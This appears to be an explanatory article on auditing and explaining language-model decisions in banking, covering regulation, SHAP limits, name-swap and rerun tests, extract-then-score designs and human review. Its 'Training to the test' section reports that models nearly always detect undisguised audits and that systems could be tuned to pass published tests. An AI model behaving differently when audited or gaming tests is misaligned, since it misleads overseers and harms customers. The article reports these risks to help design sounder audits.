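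Other supervisors are preparing to ask about AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In Canada, Guideline E-23 on model risk, whose definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, takes effect in May 2027. Friesen (2026) writes in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers have under a year to show regulators how their AI reaches decisions. Both initiatives concern what an institution can show its supervisor, and neither gives rejected customers a new right to reasons.

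*Managing Explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank adds adequate safeguards. This may suit a fraud detector that only flags payments for review, but it doesn't help a lender with its refusal letters, because Regulation B has no exception for models that predict well.

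### A checklist that names SHAP and LIME

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publishes guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. *Task 3* of that guidance lists LIME and SHAP among the "supplementary" tools for models that people can't interpret directly, but doesn't require either. It tells organisations to ask which such tools are "reliable enough in the context of our particular AI system", and whether testing has shown that the results will inform people and not mislead them.

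The ICO also warns that these tools are imperfect approximations and that relying on them too much may mislead. Its checklist has organisations confirm that they have told staff and affected people about this limitation. Citing the guidance as an endorsement of SHAP therefore leaves out its main condition.

The ICO advises organisations to prioritise interpretable models and avoid "black box" systems when they use social or demographic data, a category that includes measurements of human behaviour. It also writes that standards in financial services largely require fully transparent systems for credit decisions. A lender that follows this advice would use something like a scorecard and could read the reasons for a decision directly from it.

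The guidance predates the widespread use of language models, and its examples of opaque models are random forests and other ensembles, support vector machines, and neural networks, including recurrent and convolutional ones. It recommends explaining "variable importance and interaction effects", which assumes that the input consists of variables. A bank applying this to a prompt would first have to decide whether to treat words, sentences or whole documents as the variables. The checklist does not cover that choice or the output score.

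Some items are also easy to tick without evidence. In one, organisations confirm that they are "confident" the tools suit their application, but the item sets no test or error rate to justify that confidence. Another calls for explanations that are plausible, accurate and easy to understand. These qualities can conflict, and a reviewer who reads only the finished explanation can't judge its accuracy.

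### Can current methods meet these duties?

Guo, Wu and Yiu argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, that current explanation methods cannot satisfy regulators' explainability requirements for financial systems built on language models. They examine six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the US and the UK, and describe the present situation as "regulatory compliance theater". They call for either a fundamental advance in interpretability or limits on deployment that match what current methods can do.

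Their technical objections are mostly sound, but some apply only to particular ways of using the tools. Exact SHAP is infeasible on single tokens, but Chen and Guo could try every coalition of whole document sections. LIME's rankings vary between runs, though more model calls reduce the random part of that variation. The paper's hint tests on reasoning traces are a good reason not to copy a model's stated reasons into a letter unchecked. None of these objections applies to changing one fact in a file and rerunning the model many times.

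To show what is at stake, the paper also cites the 72% of UK financial firms that use AI and the more than $5 trillion that US consumers owe in credit. Neither figure measures how many decisions language models make.

The legal half of the argument depends on what each duty demands, and they don't all demand the same thing:

| Duty | What the explanation has to get right | Does it need the model's internal mechanism? |
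|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Possibly, but the effect of changed data may be enough |
| Regulation B | The principal reasons, drawn from factors the lender actually considered | No, but the reasons must be the real ones |
| AI Act, Article 13 | What a deployer needs in order to interpret the output | No, unless the output makes no sense without it |

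None of these duties clearly requires a circuit or a complete account of the computation. The GDPR comes closest, because the "principles actually applied" could be hard to state for a language model with no written scoring rule. But the Court rejected exhaustive technical descriptions and accepted that showing how different data would have changed the result could be enough. The wording of the rules therefore makes "cannot satisfy" too strong a claim.

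In practice, Guo and colleagues have a better case. An accurate reason must still be faithful in one respect: the stated fact must have contributed to the refusal. If a language model decides from a long file, the lender can't simply look up which facts contributed, and a convincing but false reason would breach Regulation B.

Different duties can also require different tests of the same decision. The invented model refuses a loan if the file contains either missed payments or a court judgment. Suppose an applicant has both. In a US notice, the lender should probably list both as principal reasons. Shapley values would lead it to do so, while removing one fact at a time would suggest that neither mattered. If an EU applicant asks what would have happened without the missed payments, the right answer is that the model would still have refused. Removing that fact gives this answer, but its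 Shapley value could easily lead the applicant to expect an approval. A lender operating in both places would need both results, and would also have to remove the two facts together to learn that only this leads to an approval.

A lender can also avoid much of the problem by changing the system instead of the explanation. It can use a language model only to extract facts from the file, such as the number of missed payments, and use a scorecard to make the decision. The reasons for a refusal then come from the scorecard, and an employee can check each extracted fact against the documents. The model could still misread a bank statement, but the applicant would see the wrong figure in the notice and could dispute it.

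## What could a checklist credibly require?

A checklist item is useful only if a faulty system can fail it. Three questions show whether it can:

1. Can the deployer produce the evidence?
2. Could the evidence come out badly?
3. Would a bad result change anything?

These questions and the table of requirements below are a synthesis, not a published standard. Many of the ideas come from audit and design proposals from 2025 and 2026, which are cited where each idea appears.

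The item "attach a SHAP plot" passes the first question and fails the other two. Any deployer can run the software on a prompt and attach the chart. But the item doesn't specify how to divide the prompt into pieces, which output score to explain or how to remove a piece, so a deployer who dislikes one chart can change a setting and submit another whose scores also add up. The item also sets no limit that a chart could exceed, so even a plot with the customer's nationality at the top would satisfy it.

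A checklist could require a bank to change only the customer's name in 300 complaints and report how many decisions change and in which direction. The bank can do this with ordinary access to the model. The results could be embarrassing, and the bank can decide beforehand what it will do if they are.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that explanations computed after the fact can't help people challenge a decision, because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind it. That is a fair objection to a chart of word scores, but a test that removes a mistaken entry and checks whether the decision changes can support a challenge regardless of how the model reasoned.

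Some lawyers expect supervisors to want tests too. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) discusses an industry framework with 230 control objectives. The law firm predicts that examiners will ask where each control operates, who owns it and what the test evidence shows, and won't accept a narrative alone.

### The requirements

| Requirement | Evidence | Who supplies it | What counts as failure |
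|---|---|---|---|
| State the question each explanation answers | One sentence, such as "Would the decision change without the missed payment?" | Deployer | The method answers a different question |
| Change decision-relevant facts | The altered texts, with the decisions before and after | Deployer | A fact that should matter has no effect, or one that shouldn't matter has an effect |
| Repeat identical runs | How often the decision changes when the input doesn't | Deployer | The rate exceeds a limit set before the test |
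| Disclose the settings of any attribution | Pieces, output score, removal rule and number of runs | Deployer or tool vendor | Another analyst can't reproduce the top-ranked pieces |
| Keep logs | Full prompt, retrieved documents, settings, model version and reply | Deployer | An auditor can't reconstruct the input to a sampled decision |
| Check source citations | A sample of cited passages beside the originals | Deployer | A passage doesn't exist or doesn't support the statement |
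| Retest after changes | The same tests on the new model, prompt or search system | Deployer, after notice from the provider | The new version goes live without results, or fails a limit the old one met |
| Offer human review | How many planted errors reviewers catch, and how often they overturn a decision | Deployer | Reviewers miss most planted errors or lack the power to overturn |
| Obtain evidence only the provider has | Notice of updates, retirement dates and any relevant tests of the model's internals | Provider | The provider won't supply evidence that the use depends on |

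The limits should depend on the use. A rerun rate of 3% may be tolerable for sorting letters but not for refusing loans. The OCC's framework similarly suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow. Before the test, a deployer should write down each limit and what it will do if the system exceeds it, such as sending the affected cases to staff or suspending the system. Otherwise, the deployer can decide afterwards that any result was acceptable.

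### Where the evidence can mislead

The second requirement resembles BNY's experiments, after which Pawar and colleagues recommended treating a model's stated reasons as testable claims. Changing one fact without changing anything else is hard. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told two language models to rewrite bank complaints in different styles while preserving every fact. Two other models then checked a sample. One flagged a material change of fact in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%, and they seldom flagged the same ones. A bank should therefore have a person read its altered complaints, or make edits small enough for a program to verify, such as replacing a name.

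The format of the question can also affect an audit's results. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) compares four audits that covered Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options. A vendor's audit of Jev and an open model found that changing pronouns shifted 1% to 18% of verdicts. Another audit found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios, which it attributed partly to answers going to a "don't know" option. A bank should therefore test the exact prompt, options and settings it will use on customers' complaints.

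Logs don't make a random decision repeatable, but they can help an auditor check how often the model reaches the same decision. With the full prompt and the model version used at the time, an auditor can run the prompt 100 times and see whether the recorded decision comes up 98 times or 55. The auditor also needs any retrieved documents, because leaving them out would change the prompt. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) goes too far in arguing that nobody can validate an audit log afterwards if identical inputs can produce different recommendations.

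To check a citation, a program can confirm that the passage exists, and a person then has to judge whether it supports the statement. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system that automates the first check. A language model drafts rules from legislation and tags each one with its source, and if a tag is missing or invalid, the software looks for a passage with a similar meaning. A checklist should count an invalid tag as an error even if the software finds a plausible replacement. A statement that passes both checks has a basis, though the model may have produced it from its training data rather than from the passage.

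Checks on the wording of decision letters have a similar limit. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) proposes using formal rules to check whether public agencies' explanations are legally adequate. Such a check could catch a letter that omits a required reason, but it could not detect that a stated reason had no influence on the model.

### A bank's complaint triage

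Suppose a bank uses a language model to label complaints "urgent" or "standard". The bank takes 300 past complaints and makes two versions of each, identical except that the customer is named Emily Clark in one and Fatima Khan in the other. The model labels each version separately.

If no label changes, the bank can calculate an upper bound on the true rate of change, $p$. The chance of seeing no changes in 300 independent complaints is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

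$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 1.2%.) The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of complaints, so a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000. After finding no labels that depend on the name in 300 complaints, a bank with 50,000 similar complaints a year could still have almost 500 such labels.

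If some labels do change, the bank needs to know how many would have changed anyway. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, set out a procedure for this in medicine, and the bank can adapt it:

1. Run both versions of every complaint twice, in random order, which takes 1,200 calls.
2. Compare Emily's first label with Fatima's to get the swap rate.
3. Compare Emily's two labels with each other, and Fatima's two with each other, and average the results to get the rerun rate.
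4. Count how many of the labels that changed between names went against each name.

Suppose 12 labels (4%) change with the name, and an average of 9 (3%) change on identical reruns. The gap is too small to establish that the name mattered. But it doesn't establish that the model is fair either. For a single complaint with two possible labels, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

$$\text{expected swap rate} = \frac{f_A + f_B}{2} + \delta^2$$

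where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the rerun rates for the two names and $\delta$ is the difference the name makes to the probability of "urgent". If a complaint has a 50% chance of being urgent under one name and 60% under the other, its rerun rates are 50% and 48%, and its expected swap rate is 50%. A ten-point bias has raised the rate of change by only one point above the average of 49%.

This undermines a conclusion in *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), which tested 11 models in ten domains. Changing demographic details altered 2.2% of decisions on average, and the rate was within a 5% noise baseline in every domain. The paper infers that safeguards against demographic bias broadly work, which may be true, but a rate within the noise can't establish it.

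The direction of the changes is more informative. If the name makes no difference, each changed label is equally likely to go either way. Suppose the Fatima version lost the "urgent" label in 10 of the 12 cases and gained it in 2. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so the bank should investigate, even though the swap rate looked unremarkable. A 6–6 split would give no sign of an average bias, although opposite effects in different kinds of complaint could cancel out.

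The bank also has to measure the rerun rate for its own model and task. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran five models ten times each, and a sixth model six times, on 16 invented medical cases. The share of pairs of identical runs that disagreed ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. For one model, it was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious about controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for the second decision, so some of the disagreement may reflect a vague question. The bank should therefore define "urgent" before it blames the model for inconsistency. It should also run the test at the live system's temperature.

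### What the name test can't show

An audit needs more than one name per group, because the model may react to something particular about a name such as "Emily". *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names per group for this reason. It also reports the smallest effect the audit could have detected, so readers can judge how much bias a null result rules out. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, adds a control that replaces a name with another from the same gender and racial group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If labels change as often after that swap as after a swap between groups, the model is probably sensitive to names in general.

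Irrelevant details other than names could also affect a decision. In the finance scenarios of *When Names Change Verdicts*, authority cues, such as an analyst's credentials, changed 22.6% of decisions, and differences in framing changed 20.4%.

Priest's study is close to the bank's case. Priest rewrote each of 1,000 real complaints from a US public database in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, places, levels of education and social positions. Three systems chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better overall, but no gap in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. A bank could therefore find almost no difference between groups while individual customers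 gained or lost a refund because of their phrasing. Priest recommends reporting the two results separately.

One attempted fix rewrote every complaint in a single plain style before the decision. For GPT-4o mini, this cut the gaps linked to education and social position by about 90%. For Jev, it reversed two gaps, so the previously favoured groups did worse. It didn't make individual decisions detectably more stable for either. The bank would have to test such a fix as thoroughly as the original system.

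The name test also doesn't establish that the labels are right, since a system that marks every complaint "standard" would pass. The bank should therefore also change facts that ought to affect the label. Priest added a documented bank error and a financial loss to 200 complaints, which raised the average remedy by 0.76 to 1.17 steps on the three-step scale. The remedy fell in a second version, which made the problem the customer's own fault or part of the agreed terms. The difference between the two versions was at least 49 times the largest gap between writing styles, so the small gaps between styles weren't due to the systems ignoring the text.

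Finally, the test doesn't show why a particular customer's complaint got its label. To find out, the bank has to change the facts in that complaint and see whether the label changes, or use a system that makes the reasons visible.

### Let the model extract and a rule decide

An extract-then-score system, in which the language model only extracts facts and a readable scorecard decides, could handle complaints as well as loans. For the triage, the bank might use these points, with 5 or more making a complaint urgent:

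| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Loss above £500 | 3 |
| Illness, bereavement or similar hardship | 3 |
| More than 30 days since the first complaint | 2 |

A customer who lost £1,200 and first complained 40 days ago scores 5. The complaint is urgent because of the loss and the delay, and it would be standard without either one. This explanation is exact, so nobody has to estimate it from altered prompts.

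Several recent proposals divide the work this way. In *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), a model extracts facts from procurement documents, keeping the supporting passages where it can, and coded rules decide whether an offer is valid. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026) applies the idea to travel pricing. The model extracts details and picks from fixed options, a conventional program does all the arithmetic, and staff can override the result at three points. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) adds a rule for failures. If the model's assessment is unavailable, the system records that the basis for a decision is incomplete and doesn't approve the claim.

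The model can still extract facts incorrectly. If it reads £1,200 as £120, the complaint scores 2 and is classed as standard. The customer can catch this if the bank's reply states the figure, but an omission is harder to notice. The model might miss the words "since my husband died" and record no hardship, and quoting the complaint can't prove that a fact is absent from it. The reply should list the facts that the system looked for and didn't find, and staff should read a sample of complaints in full.

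Small error rates also add up. If a form has ten fields and the model reads each correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, about 18% of complaints will have at least one wrong field. Many of those errors won't change the label, so the bank should report both how often complaints have a wrong field and how often those errors change the label.

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* bases its guarantee of zero changed decisions on the fact that a rule gives the same decision whenever it receives the same facts. But the model may extract different facts on another run, or be less likely to recognise hardship in an informal letter, so the bank still needs the name test and the reruns, now on the extracted fields as well as the final label. If it stores those fields, anyone can recalculate an old decision without the old model.

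The scorecard can be wrong too. Suppose a customer writes that the bank gave her new address to a violent former partner. If she has lost no money, mentions no illness or similar hardship, and is complaining for the first time, her complaint scores zero. A field for "other serious harm" could send such cases directly to staff. If a language model drafts the rules, as in *Confidently Wrong*, a person should check them before use, because one bad rule affects every case it covers.

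This design suits decisions that a bank can reduce to a reasonable list of facts. It would work less well for legal or medical advice, because the useful part of the answer may be the judgement that connects the facts.

### Can small firms afford it?

The calls are cheap. The name test needs 1,200 calls, which take about 20 minutes at one second each. If each call is about the size of the rewriting calls in Priest's study, the test uses roughly 730,000 tokens. Staff time costs more, because someone has to choose the complaints, check the edits and investigate the failures. In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals and argue that budgets and the need for fast responses, as well as accuracy and regulation, constrain the choice of explanation methods.

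Requiring tests could favour large institutions. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that US hospitals serving poorer patients and those with limited English are among the least able to pay for repeated runs, although bias could do the most harm there. Industry groups could share test cases and software, and a small firm could start by testing its most consequential type of decision. The OCC's examiners are already meant to consider a bank's size and complexity, according to Morrison Foerster. But a small lender's refusal can hurt an applicant as much as a large lender's. If a firm can't afford to test a system that refuses loans, it has a good reason to use a scorecard instead.

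### Training to the test

A shared test would be easier to game, because a provider could train a model on the published cases, or a bank could adjust its prompt until the model passed them. Priest also warns that a firm could tune its system in its own favour while still passing tests for differences between groups.

Models may also detect an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. But the models nearly always identified an undisguised audit. When two otherwise identical candidates appeared side by side, the models declared a tie whether the candidates differed in race or in a hobby. A tie in such a test is therefore weak evidence about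 how a model treats applicants one at a time.

A model may recognise an audit without changing its behaviour. Still, a bank can reduce the risk that recognition affects the results by drawing fresh cases from its own complaints, keeping them private and submitting each version separately in the normal format. It can also check that the test works by planting disparities of known size, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. Their measurements tracked the planted disparities, which makes their lack of findings more credible.

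### Rented models

A bank that rents a model can run most of the tests in the table, but it doesn't control when the model changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that providers can update a hosted model without changing its name. Hardware can also affect decisions. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same language model on two types of graphics processor with a faster, less precise number format. The format changed decisions on both processors, but often for different people. The two groups of affected people had a Jaccard index of only 0.38, while the verdicts of the fairness audits hardly changed.

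The bank can therefore resend a fixed set of complaints every month as an early warning. It shouldn't expect every label to match. When Priest resent identical texts to GPT-4o mini, 97.2% of the decisions matched the earlier ones, with no sign that the model had changed. If about 9 of the bank's 300 labels normally change and 30 change one month, the bank should pause and ask the provider what happened.

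Only the provider can answer that or run tests that need the weights. The contract should require the provider to give notice of updates and keep old versions available long enough for complaints and appeals. A small bank may have little bargaining power over these terms. If the provider refuses, the bank can run an open-weight model itself or use the rented one only to extract facts that staff can check.

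### Reviewers who approve everything

A bank can easily meet a requirement for human review by assigning an employee to press "approve". An employee who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, including the time to read the complaint. A plausible explanation from the model may make approval even more likely.

A high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness. If the model is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer will approve about 99% of its decisions. The bank can tell the difference by planting errors:

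1. Give reviewers some cases with a deliberately wrong label, mixed in with ordinary ones.
2. Count how many they correct.
3. Fix any that they miss before the label affects a customer.

Suppose reviewers catch 6 of 40 planted errors, or 15%. If they catch real errors at the same rate and the model normally mislabels 5% of complaints, review reduces the error rate only to 4.25%. Catching 90% would reduce it to 0.5%. The bank can also have reviewers label some complaints before they see the model's answer. If they disagree with the model on 12% of those complaints but change only 1% of the model's labels when they see them first, the model's answer is probably swaying them.

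The OCC's framework distinguishes review before an output takes effect from active monitoring by someone who can step in. Monitoring may suit a triage queue where staff will eventually read every complaint. A refusal that takes effect at once needs review beforehand, or at least a quick appeal to someone with the authority and time to reconsider it. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have questioned how much firms should rely on human review, and that they put more weight on overall accountability. A named executive accountable for the system has a reason to find out whether the reviewers catch errors.

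### Wait for better explanations, or judge by outcomes?

Some critics would keep language models out of high-stakes decisions for now. Others, like Guo and colleagues, would limit them to what current explanation methods can support. Such restrictions make the most sense where a mistake is hard to reverse and the person affected can't easily discover it. For example, someone who is refused a loan may lose a house, and sees only the reasons the lender chooses to give.

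A complete ban would also stop uses that staff can check, such as finding the loss and the date in a complaint. A narrower rule would let a language model extract facts for a scorecard but bar it from making the final decision unless the deployer has produced the evidence in the table. Guo and colleagues consider such hybrid systems among the counterarguments to their position. The narrower rule depends on enforcement, and if a regulator accepts incomplete evidence because the system is already in use, a ban would protect people better.

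Others think results matter more than explanations. Supervisors can measure errors, delays and differences between groups without opening the model, and a clear explanation doesn't help a customer whose complaint the bank has wrongly dismissed. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure these systems operate safely. Most of the evidence in the table also concerns what the system does rather than its explanations.

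However, outcomes can be hard to observe. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and Priest's study could measure how consistent the remedies were but not whether they were correct. Good averages can also hide cases where a customer's refund depended on phrasing. Such a customer can't learn from an error rate what to correct. To explain that, the bank has to test the facts in the customer's own complaint or use a readable rule to make the decision.
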